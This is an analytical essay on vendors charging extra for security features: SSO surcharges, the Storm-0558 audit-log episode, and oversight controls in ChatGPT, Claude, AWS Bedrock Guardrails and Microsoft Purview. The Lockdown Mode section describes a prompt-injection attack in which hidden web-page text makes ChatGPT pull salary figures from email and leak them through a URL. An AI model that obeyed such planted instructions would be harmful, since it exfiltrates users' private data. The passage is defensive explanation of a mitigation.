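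Some customers doubted that SSO was worth having. They saw an expense with little effect on the business, and tended to take an interest only after an incident. CISA suggested that they might not be aware of the benefits, and recommended explaining them more clearly. That may be right for some firms, but Gordon and Loeb showed with their model that a small firm with little to lose can also be right, considering only its own interests, to spend nothing on a tool. SSO also creates a security risk, because anyone who breaks into the central login may reach everything behind it. After intruders breached Okta in 2023, some incident responders advised firms to keep their security tools outside SSO, though the analysts CISA cites still thought SSO's benefits outweighed the risk.

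Price appears more important in a survey by Grip, which sells security for online applications. Moore (2024), in *Explaining the backlash to the SSO tax*, reports that Grip polled more than a hundred heads of information security and found that 80% of the online applications their employees used were outside the company's SSO, with the cost of SSO licences the leading reason. Grip's respondents worked at companies large enough to employ a head of security, so they could probably handle setup that a small firm could not. Grip had a commercial reason to stress the problem, as did Moore, who was writing for 1Password, which sells a password manager for applications without SSO.

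CISA had no power to compel vendors, but it recommended that they sell SSO separately from premium bundles, relax their seat minimums and write better instructions. It also suggested letting small firms pool their licences. A contractor that runs the computers of ten small offices could then buy one block of seats and divide it among them, so no office would pay for unused seats.

### The vendors' defence

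Vendors defend the surcharge by pointing to the cost of supporting SSO and to which customers can afford to pay. The first argument has some truth in it. Moore quotes Klaas Pieter Annema, an engineering manager at the design software company Sketch, who said that connecting to Google's and Microsoft's login systems was easy but some large enterprises had built peculiar systems of their own. Supporting those took so much time that Sketch created a rotating support job. Customers can also lock themselves out of their accounts while setting up SSO.

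Chahin accepted that SSO costs money to maintain but objected to the size of the charge. If a plan with SSO costs three times as much as one without, he asked, does maintaining SSO account for two-thirds of the cost of the whole product? Tuple, which makes pair-programming software, charged about double for its plan with SSO. In *SSO should be table stakes*, its chief executive, Orenstein (2022), admitted that SSO cost "close to nothing after a little automation" and that the company had charged for it because it needed the money. The post was also an advertisement, announcing that every Tuple plan would now include SSO, but companies rarely admit to a markup in their advertising.

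Vendors' pricing also fits badly with the support argument. Vendors mostly do the work of connecting a login system once per customer, but most of the surcharges on Chahin's list rise with every seat. At GitHub's listed prices, a firm with 12 users would pay an extra $204 a month for SSO and a firm with 1,000 users would pay an extra $17,000, before any discount. The larger firm's login system may well be more difficult to support, but it seems unlikely to need 83 times as much support every month.

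If support costs were the main reason for charging extra, vendors would charge for difficult connections and include easy ones for free, as some do. Langhammer found that Bitrise included standard SSO in its cheaper plans and kept custom connections for the expensive ones. Gaynor (2025) reports in *The SSO Tax is Smart Business, and Bad Security* that Slack, the workplace chat service, includes Google login in its cheapest paid plan and charges more for SAML, a standard that large companies use to connect their own login systems. Support costs can therefore justify charging for custom connections, but they don't explain why so many vendors leave simple ones out of their cheaper plans.

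The argument about ability to pay explains much more. In *Site of Shame*, an early reply to Chahin, Mitchell (2020), a lawyer who writes about software, treated a need for SSO as a mark of businesses with revenue and headcount. O'Leary, whose company helps software vendors add SSO to their products, gives the fullest version in *An unpopular perspective on the SSO tax*. O'Leary argues that customers on the top plan pay mainly for being the kind of customer that needs SSO, rather than for SSO itself, and that vendors use the money to keep their cheaper plans generous. This is the tiering that Mussa and Rosen described, and here a vendor readily agrees that vendors do it.

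In O'Leary's example, half the customers will pay just under $10 for a product and half will pay just under $40. A vendor that has to charge a single price does best at about $39, and sells nothing to the first group. If it can charge the groups $5 and $36 instead, it earns $41 from each pair of customers, and both groups are better off.

O'Leary admits that the example is contrived. As with Deneckere and McAfee's damaged goods, whether everyone gains depends on what the vendor would do if it had to charge a single price. With four small customers for every large one, it would charge everyone a little under $10. Under the two-price scheme, the large customer would instead pay $36 for the same product. The small customers would pay about $5 less, but they would lose SSO if the cheap version lacks it. Online software firms often have many more small customers than large ones, so O'Leary's example,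 in which everyone gains, may not be typical.

Wanting SSO is also an imperfect sign of wealth. Zeltser argues in *Withholding Single Sign-On from SaaS Customers is Bad for Business and Security* that even small organisations now need it, so wanting it doesn't show that a customer has a large budget or gets much value from the product. O'Leary concedes that some customers need SSO and can't afford it, and says that a customer spending more than $10,000 a year can almost always get it at a discount by pushing for one. The firms most likely to pay the full listed surcharge are therefore those too small to have a salesperson to negotiate with, even though the surcharge is meant to fall on richer customers.

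CISA's interviews, though, partly support O'Leary. The small firms that doubted the value of SSO would not have paid much for it, while many large firms have security departments that require it. Such a feature separates the two groups well, even if some firms end up in the wrong one. Vendors could use other features to separate them, but O'Leary expects that these would be more central to the product, so customers on the cheaper plans would get worse software.

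Orenstein expected to lose money at first and put SSO in every Tuple plan only once the company was comfortably profitable. Tuple then tried to attract large customers with service guarantees, custom contract terms, volume discounts and "better auditing and control", which is itself an oversight feature. Gaynor's proposal has a similar drawback, because it would give all customers basic SSO but charge for more advanced tools, including SCIM, the standard that closes a departing employee's accounts automatically. Small firms would gain a safer login but still have to close old accounts by hand.

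Neither argument accounts for the harm that a breach at one company can do to others. Moore quotes Ed Contreras, head of information security at Frost Bank, who called the surcharge "an atrocity" because SSO protects both the bank and the supplier. Langhammer cites Target, the American retailer, which hackers broke into in 2013 through one of its suppliers. Such harm is an externality, so the supplier has little reason to consider it when deciding whether to pay for SSO. Zeltser adds that the software vendor also takes on risk, because without SSO it has to store login details and check them with its own code.

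### The log that caught Storm-0558

Microsoft Purview Audit records what people do in Microsoft's online office software, so that administrators can investigate suspected break-ins. Until 2023, the standard version kept its records for 90 days. The premium version came with the top licences, E5 for companies and G5 for government, and kept them for a year by default. It also recorded events that the standard version missed, including what staff typed when searching their email and files. The most important of these extra records was MailItemsAccessed, which tracks access to the contents of mailboxes.

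In May 2023 a hacking group began reading the email of Microsoft customers, and eventually reached 22 organisations and more than 500 people. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and investigators link it to the Chinese government. Its victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the American ambassador in Beijing. The group had obtained a Microsoft signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems use to confirm that a user has logged in. With the key, the group could forge proof of a login without knowing anyone's password. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks meant it also worked for business mailboxes.

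The US State Department was the first to notice the intrusion, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major incidents for the US government. The department had bought G5 licences and used MailItemsAccessed logs to learn which applications normally opened its mailboxes. Its analysts then wrote rules that raised an alarm when any other application did, including one they called "Big Yellow Taxi". They saw odd activity on 15 June, and the next day that rule produced several alerts and the department contacted Microsoft. The rule had raised false alarms before, and this activity too could have been innocent, but the analysts investigated anyway.

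CISA and the FBI knew of no audit log other than MailItemsAccessed that would have detected the activity, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft to expand free cloud logging following recent hacks*. When CISA later reproduced the group's method of taking emails, it concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in that log. The entries were useful only to customers that had paid for them and were checking them.

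Few if any of the other victims had the premium log. Microsoft told the Commerce Department about the break-in on 23 June, a week after the State Department had raised the alarm. It first said the intruders had taken data on 21 June, but later logs showed they had gained access by 6 June. Microsoft switched on the premium log for Commerce, but this recorded only what happened from then on. For earlier activity, Commerce had to ask Microsoft for records the company kept for its own use, and it received only part of what it wanted.

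British victims also lacked the premium log, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre could not check what Microsoft told it about earlier activity. Microsoft initially suspected, wrongly, that the group was stealing login tokens from people's devices, so the centre spent the first two days of its investigation collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could.

A customer could not buy missing logs after a break-in, because Microsoft had never recorded the events. Commerce, for example, could not have bought a record of early June. Logs are therefore hard to value, since a customer has to decide whether to pay before it knows if it will ever need them. Firms that decline will rarely find out what the logs would have shown.

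The State Department's purchase also protected the other 21 organisations, because its report led Microsoft to find them and cut off the intruders' access. Those organisations had paid nothing towards the State Department's licences or analysts. Microsoft had lost control of the key without noticing, so in effect it had been charging customers extra for the logs that revealed its own mistake. The Board thought that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

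However, free logs alone would not have caught the group. The Board heard that few organisations studied the MailItemsAccessed log in detail, because it produces so many entries, and that smaller ones would struggle to do so. The State Department's detection rules drew on three years' experience with unusual mailbox access, yet the intruders still took about 60,000 of its emails. A twelve-person office with the same log would probably not have noticed anything in June, but it could have checked afterwards which messages had been opened.

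### Microsoft moves the logs

Microsoft disclosed the intrusion on 11 July 2023. Over the following week security experts and officials, including the former National Cyber Director Chris Inglis, criticised the company for offering the crucial log only in its most expensive plans. On 19 July Microsoft announced that standard customers would get detailed records of email access and more than 30 other types of log at no extra cost, starting in September. It would also extend the standard retention period from 90 days to 180.

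The announcement came quickly, but Eric Goldstein, a senior CISA official, said the agency had already been working with Microsoft for several months to identify which logs customers needed. The break-in seems to have settled that negotiation, though it is impossible to say how the talks would have ended without it.

Microsoft took months to deliver what it had promised. The longer retention period began to reach customers in October 2023. Microsoft then listed 30 logs it would add to the standard version over the following months, half of them from Teams, its service for chat and meetings. A group of federal agencies tried the new logs for six months, and in February 2024 CISA announced that every agency using Purview Audit would have them, whatever its licence. Microsoft would turn most of them on automatically. Two logs of users' searches stayed off until a customer enabled them, and customers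 outside the US government had to wait longer, as Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins broadening free cloud logging capabilities* reported.

Premium customers still get features that Microsoft doesn't include in the standard plan. Their records are kept for a year by default, which they can extend to ten, and they get faster exports and automated analysis of the entries. A bank that has to keep records for years, or that feeds millions of entries into its own monitoring tools, still has a reason to buy the premium version. Microsoft therefore lost less revenue by giving away MailItemsAccessed than it would have if that log had been the only difference between the two plans.

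The Review Board wanted the rest of the industry to follow. It wrote that selling detailed security logs as a paid package "should stop." It recommended that cloud providers agree on a minimum standard, under which they would keep records of all access to customers' business data, including access by their own staff, for at least six months and give customers those records for free. Microsoft's new retention period roughly meets the six-month minimum. The Board noted that neither Microsoft's logs nor similar ones from other providers covered every type of important business data.

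### Why the logs moved and most SSO surcharges did not

When Microsoft made its announcement, Chahin's earliest entries were almost five years old, and the campaign against SSO surcharges had achieved little. Langhammer, whose company makes SSO software, blames the profits vendors make from the surcharges and their lack of embarrassment about charging them. A vendor that charges for SSO is doing what its competitors do. Orenstein even linked to Chahin's list, which was meant to shame vendors, as evidence that "just about everyone does this".

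The harm could be traced to Microsoft because it alone had sold the log and the break-in had come through its systems. The Board could name the missing record and say which victims lacked it. Harm from an SSO surcharge is much harder to trace. If a former employee of a small firm logs in with an old password and copies its files, the firm may blame its own carelessness without anyone checking whether it had turned down a $10 upgrade.

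The US government also had unusual bargaining power as a customer. It had already ordered its agencies to keep detailed logs, in memorandum M-21-31, and some of them could not fully comply on their existing Microsoft licences. CISA could therefore speak for a large buyer as well as for the public. SSO buyers, by contrast, are thousands of small firms spread across about 150 vendors. No single firm matters much to any vendor, and a vendor that drops its surcharge loses revenue while its rivals keep collecting theirs.

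Microsoft could switch on a log for millions of users without asking them to do anything, but SSO requires work from each customer. CISA's interviews suggest that many small firms would not manage it even if it were free. Including SSO in every plan may therefore bring fewer benefits than Microsoft's change did, although firms with the skills to set it up would gain at once.

Gaynor thinks governments would do harm by forbidding vendors to charge more for security, because companies develop many security features in order to sell them and might not build them if they had to give them away. The argument has some force in Microsoft's case. If the company couldn't have charged for MailItemsAccessed, it might never have offered the log, and the State Department couldn't have written its rule. The argument is weaker for SSO, which vendors have already built and which Orenstein says costs almost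 nothing to run. A vendor could also charge for a new feature for a few years and then move it to the basic plan, roughly as Microsoft did, but without a break-in it might keep putting off the move.

### The position in 2026

SSO surcharges still exist. In the first three months of 2026, Chahin's list gained or updated entries for Overleaf, Railway and several other products. Some prices have fallen. In June 2024, Moore found that HubSpot, a marketing service, offered SSO only in a plan costing $1,500 a month, while its cheapest plan cost $15. The list's September 2025 entry gives HubSpot's price with SSO as $50. If the two figures describe the same product, HubSpot's surcharge has dropped from one of the steepest to a fairly ordinary one.

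CISA's campaign has lost much of its strength. About 300 companies had signed its voluntary Secure by Design pledge, which expects vendors to include SSO in the basic version of their products, as Zeltser notes in *What to Do With Products Without SSO?*. In April 2025 the two officials who led the programme, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, resigned, leaving its future "in limbo", according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025). Bridget Bean, then CISA's acting director, said the agency's approach would "evolve" but its principles would not change, according to Cybersecurity Dive. People who followed the programme were less hopeful.

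*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (Axios, 2026) describes sweeping cuts to CISA's staff and funding. The agency was still recovering from the loss of staff in October, when it published a new strategic plan that promised closer partnerships, according to *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026). *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the agency still wants software makers to take over more of the burden from their customers, which is the idea behind Secure by Design. But that argument concerns flaws in code, and vendors can fix those flaws and still charge for SSO. Lord and Zabierek launched their own software safety organisation outside government in November 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*).

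## 2023 to 2026: security features in ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions

OpenAI and Anthropic at first sold single sign-on in an expensive plan for large customers, as most vendors on Chahin's list do. By the end of 2025, both had added it to their small-business plans at no extra charge. Neither has done the same with SCIM or with the logs and interfaces that record what staff do.

### ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Business

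OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise in 2023. By July 2024 the plan included SSO, a data retention period the customer could set, and a commitment not to train models on the customer's data. That month OpenAI added its Compliance API, which gives a workspace's owners a time-stamped record of conversations, uploaded files and the "memories" ChatGPT keeps about each user. Eight outside products, some built to collect evidence for lawsuits, worked with it from the start. OpenAI scheduled SCIM for the following week.

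In December 2025 OpenAI made the API part of a larger Compliance Logs Platform. The platform records events within minutes in files that nobody can change, so an intruder who takes over an administrator's account should not be able to erase the evidence. It also added logs of sign-ins, administrators' changes and use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

OpenAI was still adding oversight features for enterprise customers in autumn 2026. Their administrators can now use SCIM to control access to OpenAI's API as well as to ChatGPT, so one change in the staff directory removes a departing programmer from both. Staff can lock a chat behind a four-digit PIN, but it still appears in the employer's compliance logs, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*.

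Small firms waited longer for security features and got far fewer of them. ChatGPT Team, since renamed Business, went on sale in January 2024, but its customers could not use SSO until June 2025, when OpenAI added it "for no extra cost". OpenAI later cut the seat price from $30 to $25 a month rather than raising it to cover the addition. Customers who commit to a year now pay $20 a month per seat.

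SSO on Business is more limited than on Enterprise because it covers ChatGPT but not the API platform and comes without SCIM. Enterprise administrators can also force staff to merge or delete personal ChatGPT accounts that use the company's email domain, while OpenAI says that Business leaves this choice to each user. A bookkeeper at a small firm on Business could therefore keep pasting client records into a personal account that the firm's settings don't cover.

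The two plans also have different defaults. Connectors let ChatGPT read a firm's files in services such as Google Drive and Slack. In November 2025 they were on by default for Business and off by default for Enterprise. An administrator on either plan can change the setting, but a firm with no IT staff starts with the looser default and is less likely to check it.

### Claude Team and Claude Enterprise

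Anthropic (2024) launched Claude Enterprise in September 2024 and promoted SSO as one of its features. In summer 2025 the Team plan still lacked SSO. Anthropic's *Pricing* listed SSO, SCIM and audit logs only under Enterprise, and customers had to ask sales staff what that plan cost. Anthropic's *What is the Claude Enterprise plan?*, also from 2025, lists control over data retention as another Enterprise feature. In August 2025 Anthropic's *Claude Code and new admin controls for business plans* announced a Compliance API for Enterprise customers, thirteen months after OpenAI's.

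Anthropic added SSO to its Team plan within the next few months. By late 2025, its *Setting up Single Sign-On (SSO) on Team and Enterprise plans* covered both plans but ruled out SCIM for Team. In September 2026, Anthropic still listed audit logs, SCIM, retention controls and the Compliance API among its Enterprise extras, but no longer listed SSO. Newer extras include customer-controlled encryption keys and an option to process data only in the United States. This option adds 10% to the bill for using recent models, according to Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*.

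Team also became cheaper. In summer 2025 it cost $25 a seat per month on annual billing and required at least five members, so a two-person partnership would have paid $1,500 a year without getting SSO. Anthropic now requires only two members and charges $20 a seat, so the same partnership would pay $480 a year, including SSO.

For a firm that small, SSO provides most of what SCIM would when somebody leaves, as long as everyone has to sign in through it. Someone still has to delete the leaver's name from Claude's member list. An office of eight might have to do that once or twice a year, while a company with thousands of staff would have to do it every week and would have far more chances to forget.

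Anthropic added mostly different kinds of controls to its Team and Enterprise plans during 2025 and 2026. Team owners can choose, for the whole organisation, which websites Claude's browser extension may visit and whether staff must verify a device before using it to steer coding sessions remotely. Many of the controls Anthropic kept for Enterprise let administrators set different rules for different employees. Since April 2026 they have been able to give each group of staff its own permissions, and since July to decide which models each group can use, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*.

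Other Enterprise controls inspect plugins and prompts. In August 2026 Anthropic added a scanner that checks plugins, which are add-ons from other developers, for malicious content. It also began letting customers use their own server to check every prompt before it reaches Claude and block it if necessary (Anthropic, *Inference hooks*, 2026). An eight-person office has little use for departmental permissions and probably doesn't run a server that could check its prompts. But it could use the plugin scanner as much as a bank could, and may need it more, since nobody there is likely to inspect plugins by hand.

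Anthropic's help page for the Team plan lists role-based permissions and domain capture, which brings people who sign up with a company email address into the company's account. But its pricing table marks both features as Enterprise only. A small firm that needs either one should ask Anthropic before buying Team.

### The plans compared

By December 2026 the two small-business plans had nearly the same prices and the same gaps:

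| | ChatGPT Business | ChatGPT Enterprise | Claude Team | Claude Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSO | Since June 2025 | By July 2024 | By late 2025 | Since September 2024 |
| SCIM | No | Since July 2024 | No | By mid-2025 |
| Compliance API | No | Since July 2024 | No | Since August 2025 |
| Log of sign-ins and administrators' changes | No | Since December 2025 | No | By mid-2025 |
| Number of seats | 2 to 200 | Through sales staff | 2 to 150 | 20 or more |
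| Monthly seat price, billed annually | $20 | Through sales staff | $20 | $20, with all usage extra |

People who buy Claude for themselves get none of the features in the first four rows, even on the most expensive individual plan. Anthropic does not train its models on Team or Enterprise customers' data by default, but individual users have to opt out in their settings. Opting out is free, so Anthropic does not charge extra for this protection on any plan.

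### What an audit log costs an eight-person firm

The accountancy practice had to meet a 20-seat minimum to get an audit log, and that minimum costs a smaller firm even more. A law office with eight staff would pay $1,920 a year for Team, which includes a usage allowance for each person.

An Enterprise seat still costs $20 a month. *Claude Team vs Enterprise* (2026) reproduces that price from Anthropic's pricing page as of 27 May 2026, and a more recent guide from Morph, a software company, gives the same figure. The office would pay $4,800 a year for seats, the same as the practice, but twelve seats would be unused instead of eight. Even before anyone used Claude, it would pay $2,880 a year more than on Team.

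tl;dv, a software company, estimates that a light user costs $25 to $30 a month in total. Taking off the seat fee leaves $5 to $10 for usage, or $480 to $960 a year for eight people. The whole bill comes to between $5,280 and $5,760, about three times the cost of Team. The difference works out at $35 to $40 per person per month.

A firm with 100 light users would fill all its seats, so it would pay only the extra $5 to $10 per user for usage. The small office pays four to seven times as much per user for the same upgrade. Mussa and Rosen's model would suggest the reverse, though Anthropic still collects more from large customers through their usage.

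Heavy users change the calculation, because tl;dv estimates that each costs $150 to $500 a month or more. If one of the eight lawyers used Claude heavily enough to cost $150 a month and the other seven cost $25 each, the office would pay $6,780 a year on Enterprise, including the empty seats. On Team, it could pay $2,880 a year by buying the heavy user a premium seat at $100 a month and keeping standard seats for the rest. The upgrade would then cost $3,900 a year, assuming that the premium seat's allowance was large enough. The usage estimates date from when Opus 4.8 was one of Anthropic's main models, and usage may well cost less with the models that have replaced it, although the empty seats would cost the same.

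The office might also lose API credits by upgrading. Team includes monthly credits for running a customer's own programs on Anthropic's API, and Enterprise does not. In an example from Anthropic that Morph repeats, three standard and two premium seats come with $260 in credits a month, and another premium seat adds $100. A standard seat must therefore come with $20, so the office's eight seats would bring $160 a month, or $1,920 a year, which is exactly what the office pays for the seats. Most law offices don't write software and would never spend the credits, but the log would be much more expensive for one that did.

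Enterprise also requires a bigger commitment. Customers can pay for Team monthly, at $25 a seat, while Enterprise runs for a year, and those who buy it online can't remove seats during the year. These online customers also prepay for usage through a shared balance, and if it runs out, no one can continue until someone adds to it. On Team, each person has a separate allowance, so one person's heavy use doesn't reduce anyone else's.

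For this money the office also gets the other Enterprise features. If the office wanted only the log, it might do better to rely on SSO. Its login system will probably record who signed in to Claude and when, but it won't show which files they uploaded. CISA suggests that small firms pool their licences, which would solve the problem of empty seats, since three eight-person offices could fill 24. But the firms would then share one Claude organisation, and lawyers could hardly agree to that, because whoever controlled its Compliance API could read all three firms' chats.

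Some small firms have to buy an Enterprise plan whether or not they want the log. Among Anthropic's chat plans, only Enterprise supports HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records. A clinic with eight staff that wanted to put patients' records into Claude's chat service would have to buy 20 seats.

The same office could not do this calculation for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Enterprise?* directs organisations to the sales team and gives no price. Anthropic sold its Enterprise plan the same way until February 2026, when it began selling the plan online. The audit log is still expensive for eight people, but they can now see the price and buy it without going through a salesperson.

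### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI treated Lockdown Mode, another security feature, differently. It is meant to protect users from prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI model reads. For example, someone might ask ChatGPT to summarise a web page that contains hidden text telling it to look up salary figures in the user's email and then open a web address with those figures in it. If ChatGPT obeys, the attacker can read the figures from the request that arrives at their server. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* points out that models cannot reliably tell instructions from data. A provider therefore cannot fix the problem just by training the model.

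Lockdown Mode is meant to block the last step of an attack, when the data leaves. It switches off the tools an attacker would use, so it does not depend on the model detecting the attack. In this mode, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. ChatGPT cannot fetch images from the web or download files for analysis, and code written in Canvas, its editing window, cannot connect to the internet. The mode also disables deep research, which compiles long reports from many sources, and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks by itself. On personal and Business accounts, it blocks live access to outside services where that access conflicts with the mode's protections.

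These restrictions leave several gaps. A malicious instruction in an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong, even if it can't send data out. The mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* also warns that data could still escape through apps the customer has allowed, or by techniques nobody has discovered yet.

On 13 February 2026 OpenAI released Lockdown Mode to Enterprise customers and to its plans for universities, healthcare organisations and teachers. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) described the mode as intended for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and unnecessary for most people. On 4 June the company began extending it to Business accounts and personal accounts, including free ones.

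The extension cost users nothing, but the mode is off by default. A free user who has never heard of prompt injection is unlikely to look for the mode in the security settings, and anyone who turns it on loses many of ChatGPT's most useful functions. In February, OpenAI also introduced "Elevated Risk" labels, which appear beside risky settings and explain what could go wrong. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* gives the example of allowing Codex to use the network. The labels offer less protection than the mode, but users see them without having to search.

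Enterprise customers still have more control over the mode. Their administrators can assign staff to a role that imposes it, and those staff remain restricted until an owner removes them from the role. Administrators can also decide which apps still work under the mode. On OpenAI's Business plan, each member turns the mode on individually and can turn it off again for a single chat, so the owner of a small firm can ask staff to use it but cannot enforce it.

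OpenAI said on launch day that it planned to bring the mode to consumers, so the four-month delay looks more like a cautious release than an attempt to charge for it. The company also had little to gain by charging. Agent mode and deep research are probably among the more expensive ChatGPT features to run, so a user who switches them off may save OpenAI money, and few customers would pay extra for a version of the product that does less.

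### Support costs or customer size

One explanation for these changes is that providers move a feature into cheaper plans once it needs little support. SSO fits this explanation fairly well. Vendors had long complained about the work of connecting customers' login systems, and both AI companies found ways to avoid much of it. Anthropic uses an outside supplier, WorkOS, for domain verification and SSO setup. OpenAI gives Business customers a setup wizard that covers about 30 login systems and expects them to renew their own security certificates.

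Low support costs alone do not explain why SSO reached Team before the audit log did, because the log needs less support. There is no outside system to connect, and on Claude an owner only has to export a file. Anthropic also sells the log, SCIM and the Compliance API online to any firm that will buy 20 seats, so none of them can require much help from its staff. Running them must cost something, and part of the $20 Enterprise seat fee may go towards that, since the fee buys no usage. But it is hard to see why the cost would be acceptable for a firm of 20 and too high for a firm of eight that was willing to pay it.

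The other explanation is that providers hold back the features that best separate large customers from small ones. SCIM and departmental permissions are worth far more to a company with thousands of staff than to an office where everybody knows each other. The Compliance API is most useful to firms that already have monitoring software to connect it to. Anthropic's *Claude now works with more security and compliance tools* (2026) announced links to 28 such products, and the number later passed 100. An eight-person office may not own any of them. SSO used to separate customers in the same way, but small firms increasingly want it too, as Zeltser argued, so giving it away now costs the provider less.

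This explanation also has a weakness, because the providers can identify large customers by the number of seats they need. Anthropic already caps Team seats, and since August 2026 OpenAI has limited new Business subscriptions to 200 seats. A bank with 5,000 staff could not put them all on one Team plan, even if Team had every log the bank wanted. It could buy several plans, since Anthropic lets multiple Team organisations share login settings, but that would be awkward to manage.

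The log probably matters most for firms with 20 to 150 staff, which can choose either Claude plan at the same seat price. Those that want the log must give up Team's flat price and pay for all their usage. If a firm has many heavy users, that switch could be worth far more to Anthropic than any fee it could charge for the log. On this view, a rule aimed at somewhat larger firms also keeps the eight-person office from getting the log. Anthropic could give that office access by lowering the 20-seat minimum, without adding the log to Team.

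Competition may explain the timing better than either account. OpenAI gave small businesses SSO in June 2025. Anthropic was still charging for it that summer but did the same by the end of the year. Both companies now charge $20 for a standard seat and $100 for a premium one. Neither has yet had to respond to a rival that includes audit logs at those prices.

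## 2024 to 2026: charges for content filters and agent controls

Customers can buy oversight features from companies other than the one that made the model. Amazon and Microsoft sell content filters, activity records and controls over AI agents as separately priced products, many of which work with other companies' models. These prices are easier to judge than the cost of a log that comes only with an Enterprise plan, because a customer can compare them with the price of the model or of a rival's control.

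### Amazon's content filters

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs Bedrock, a cloud service that gives developers access to models from Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and many other companies. Bedrock Guardrails is a set of optional filters for prompts and responses. An airline building a chatbot could block insults and threats with the content filters, list investment advice as a denied topic, and mask passport numbers with the sensitive information filter. Guardrails can also look for false answers by comparing a response with a source document. Another feature, which AWS calls Automated Reasoning, looks for them by testing the response against written rules, such as a hospital's treatment guidelines.

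AWS bills most of these filters by the text unit of up to 1,000 characters, so a 5,600-character text counts as six units and a 200-character prompt as one. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced an 80% cut for content filters and an 85% cut for denied topics, which brought both to $0.15 per 1,000 text units from December 2024. These cuts imply earlier prices of $0.75 and $1.

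Suppose the airline's chatbot handles a million requests a month, each with one text unit of prompt and three of response. Running the content filters on all four million units costs $600, down from $3,000 before the price cut. With denied topics added, the total is $1,200, down from $7,000.

Both filters together still cost $0.15 in August 2026, according to the price list in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock*. Developers who use a newer interface can buy them separately for the same total, paying $0.07 for content filters and $0.08 to detect prompt attacks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. The airline would pay $280 a month for content filters alone and $600 for both.

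AWS did not charge more when it improved the filters. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) describes a new Standard tier that handles misspellings better and supports up to 60 languages. It costs the same as the older Classic tier, but customers must let AWS process their text in more than one region. Mussa and Rosen's monopolist would have sold the better filter at a premium to customers such as airlines and banks.

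The filters can still be a large part of a developer's bill, because their price doesn't fall when the developer uses a cheaper model. AWS prices models by the token, which is about four characters of English text. On that basis, the airline's million requests would cost about $335 on Google's Gemma 4 31B and about $2,190 on xAI's Grok 4.3. The $600 for content filters would add about 27% to the Grok bill, but it would be nearly twice the cost of using Gemma. If models keep getting cheaper and filters do not, developers will have a growing reason to do without the filters.

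Metered pricing is better for small customers than a seat minimum. A start-up with 10,000 such requests a month would pay $6 for content filters, at the same rate as the airline. But metering also gives every customer a reason to check less. If the airline filtered only the prompts, it would save $450 a month but let through any harmful response to an innocent question. This is another externality, because the people reading those responses had no part in the decision.

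### What free filters do to the price

Several companies offer similar filters at no extra charge. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation endpoint that scores text for categories such as hate, self-harm and violence. Google includes its adjustable filters in the price of its models. Developers can also download open-weight classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, and run them on any computer that is powerful enough. gpt-oss-safeguard classifies text according to a policy that the developer writes.

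The two gpt-oss-safeguard models are free to download but cost money to run, and AWS's prices are a rough guide to how much. AWS charges $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens for the smaller model. Using it to check a million of the airline's requests, each together with its response, would cost about $125, assuming a 500-token policy and a 100-token verdict per check. The larger model would cost about $285. A longer policy would raise both figures, since the model has to process it in every check.

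At the old price of $3,000, the airline could have saved most of its bill by switching. The choice is closer at $600, because replacing the content filters with the smaller classifier would save about $5,700 a year, and a few weeks of a programmer's time could easily cost that much. Free and open filters therefore probably do limit what AWS can charge for detecting ordinary harmful content, but AWS can still charge something because customers will pay to avoid the work of switching.

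AWS's 2024 price cut fits this account but does not prove it. OpenAI's endpoint and the first Llama Guard were both available before the cut, but AWS said only that it was making Guardrails more cost-effective, and falling computing costs could also explain the cut. AWS's other prices also seem to follow its costs more than what customers would pay. It charges nothing for word lists and simple pattern matching, which any programmer could write. Automated Reasoning costs $0.17 per 1,000 text units for each set of rules, only two cents more than the content filters, even though a developer would struggle to find a free substitute for it.

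Free filters also don't always replace paid ones. They check for a fixed list of harms, which does not include giving investment advice, something a bank may want to block. A bank may also not want to send its customers' messages to a second company. Developers also have trouble judging a filter's quality. When a filter flags nothing for a month, the developer can't tell whether there was nothing to flag or the filter missed it, which is the problem Akerlof described. Developers can test filters on sample texts, but those who don't may stay with a paid product from a familiar supplier without knowing whether it is better.

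### Microsoft's charge for auditing rivals' AI

Two years after Microsoft moved its detailed email logs into the standard plan, it began charging for some records of AI use. Its Purview compliance tools can log which employees used an AI application and when. The standard audit log includes these records at no extra charge for Copilot, Microsoft's own assistant, and for applications that customers build with its Copilot Studio. For other companies' AI, such as ChatGPT Enterprise, Microsoft charges $15 per million records. *New Purview pricing options for protecting AI apps and agents* (RudraMitra, 2025) introduced this usage-based charge and several others from 1 May 2025.

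Microsoft keeps records of both Copilot and other companies' AI for the standard 180 days. If a company has auditing switched on, Copilot's records appear without further setup, according to Microsoft's guide to the logs. Microsoft doesn't record the use of other companies' AI until the customer enables pay-as-you-go billing. One record typically covers a prompt and its response. A Copilot record lists the user, the time, the application and the files Copilot opened, and it identifies the messages by code, much as Anthropic's audit log does.

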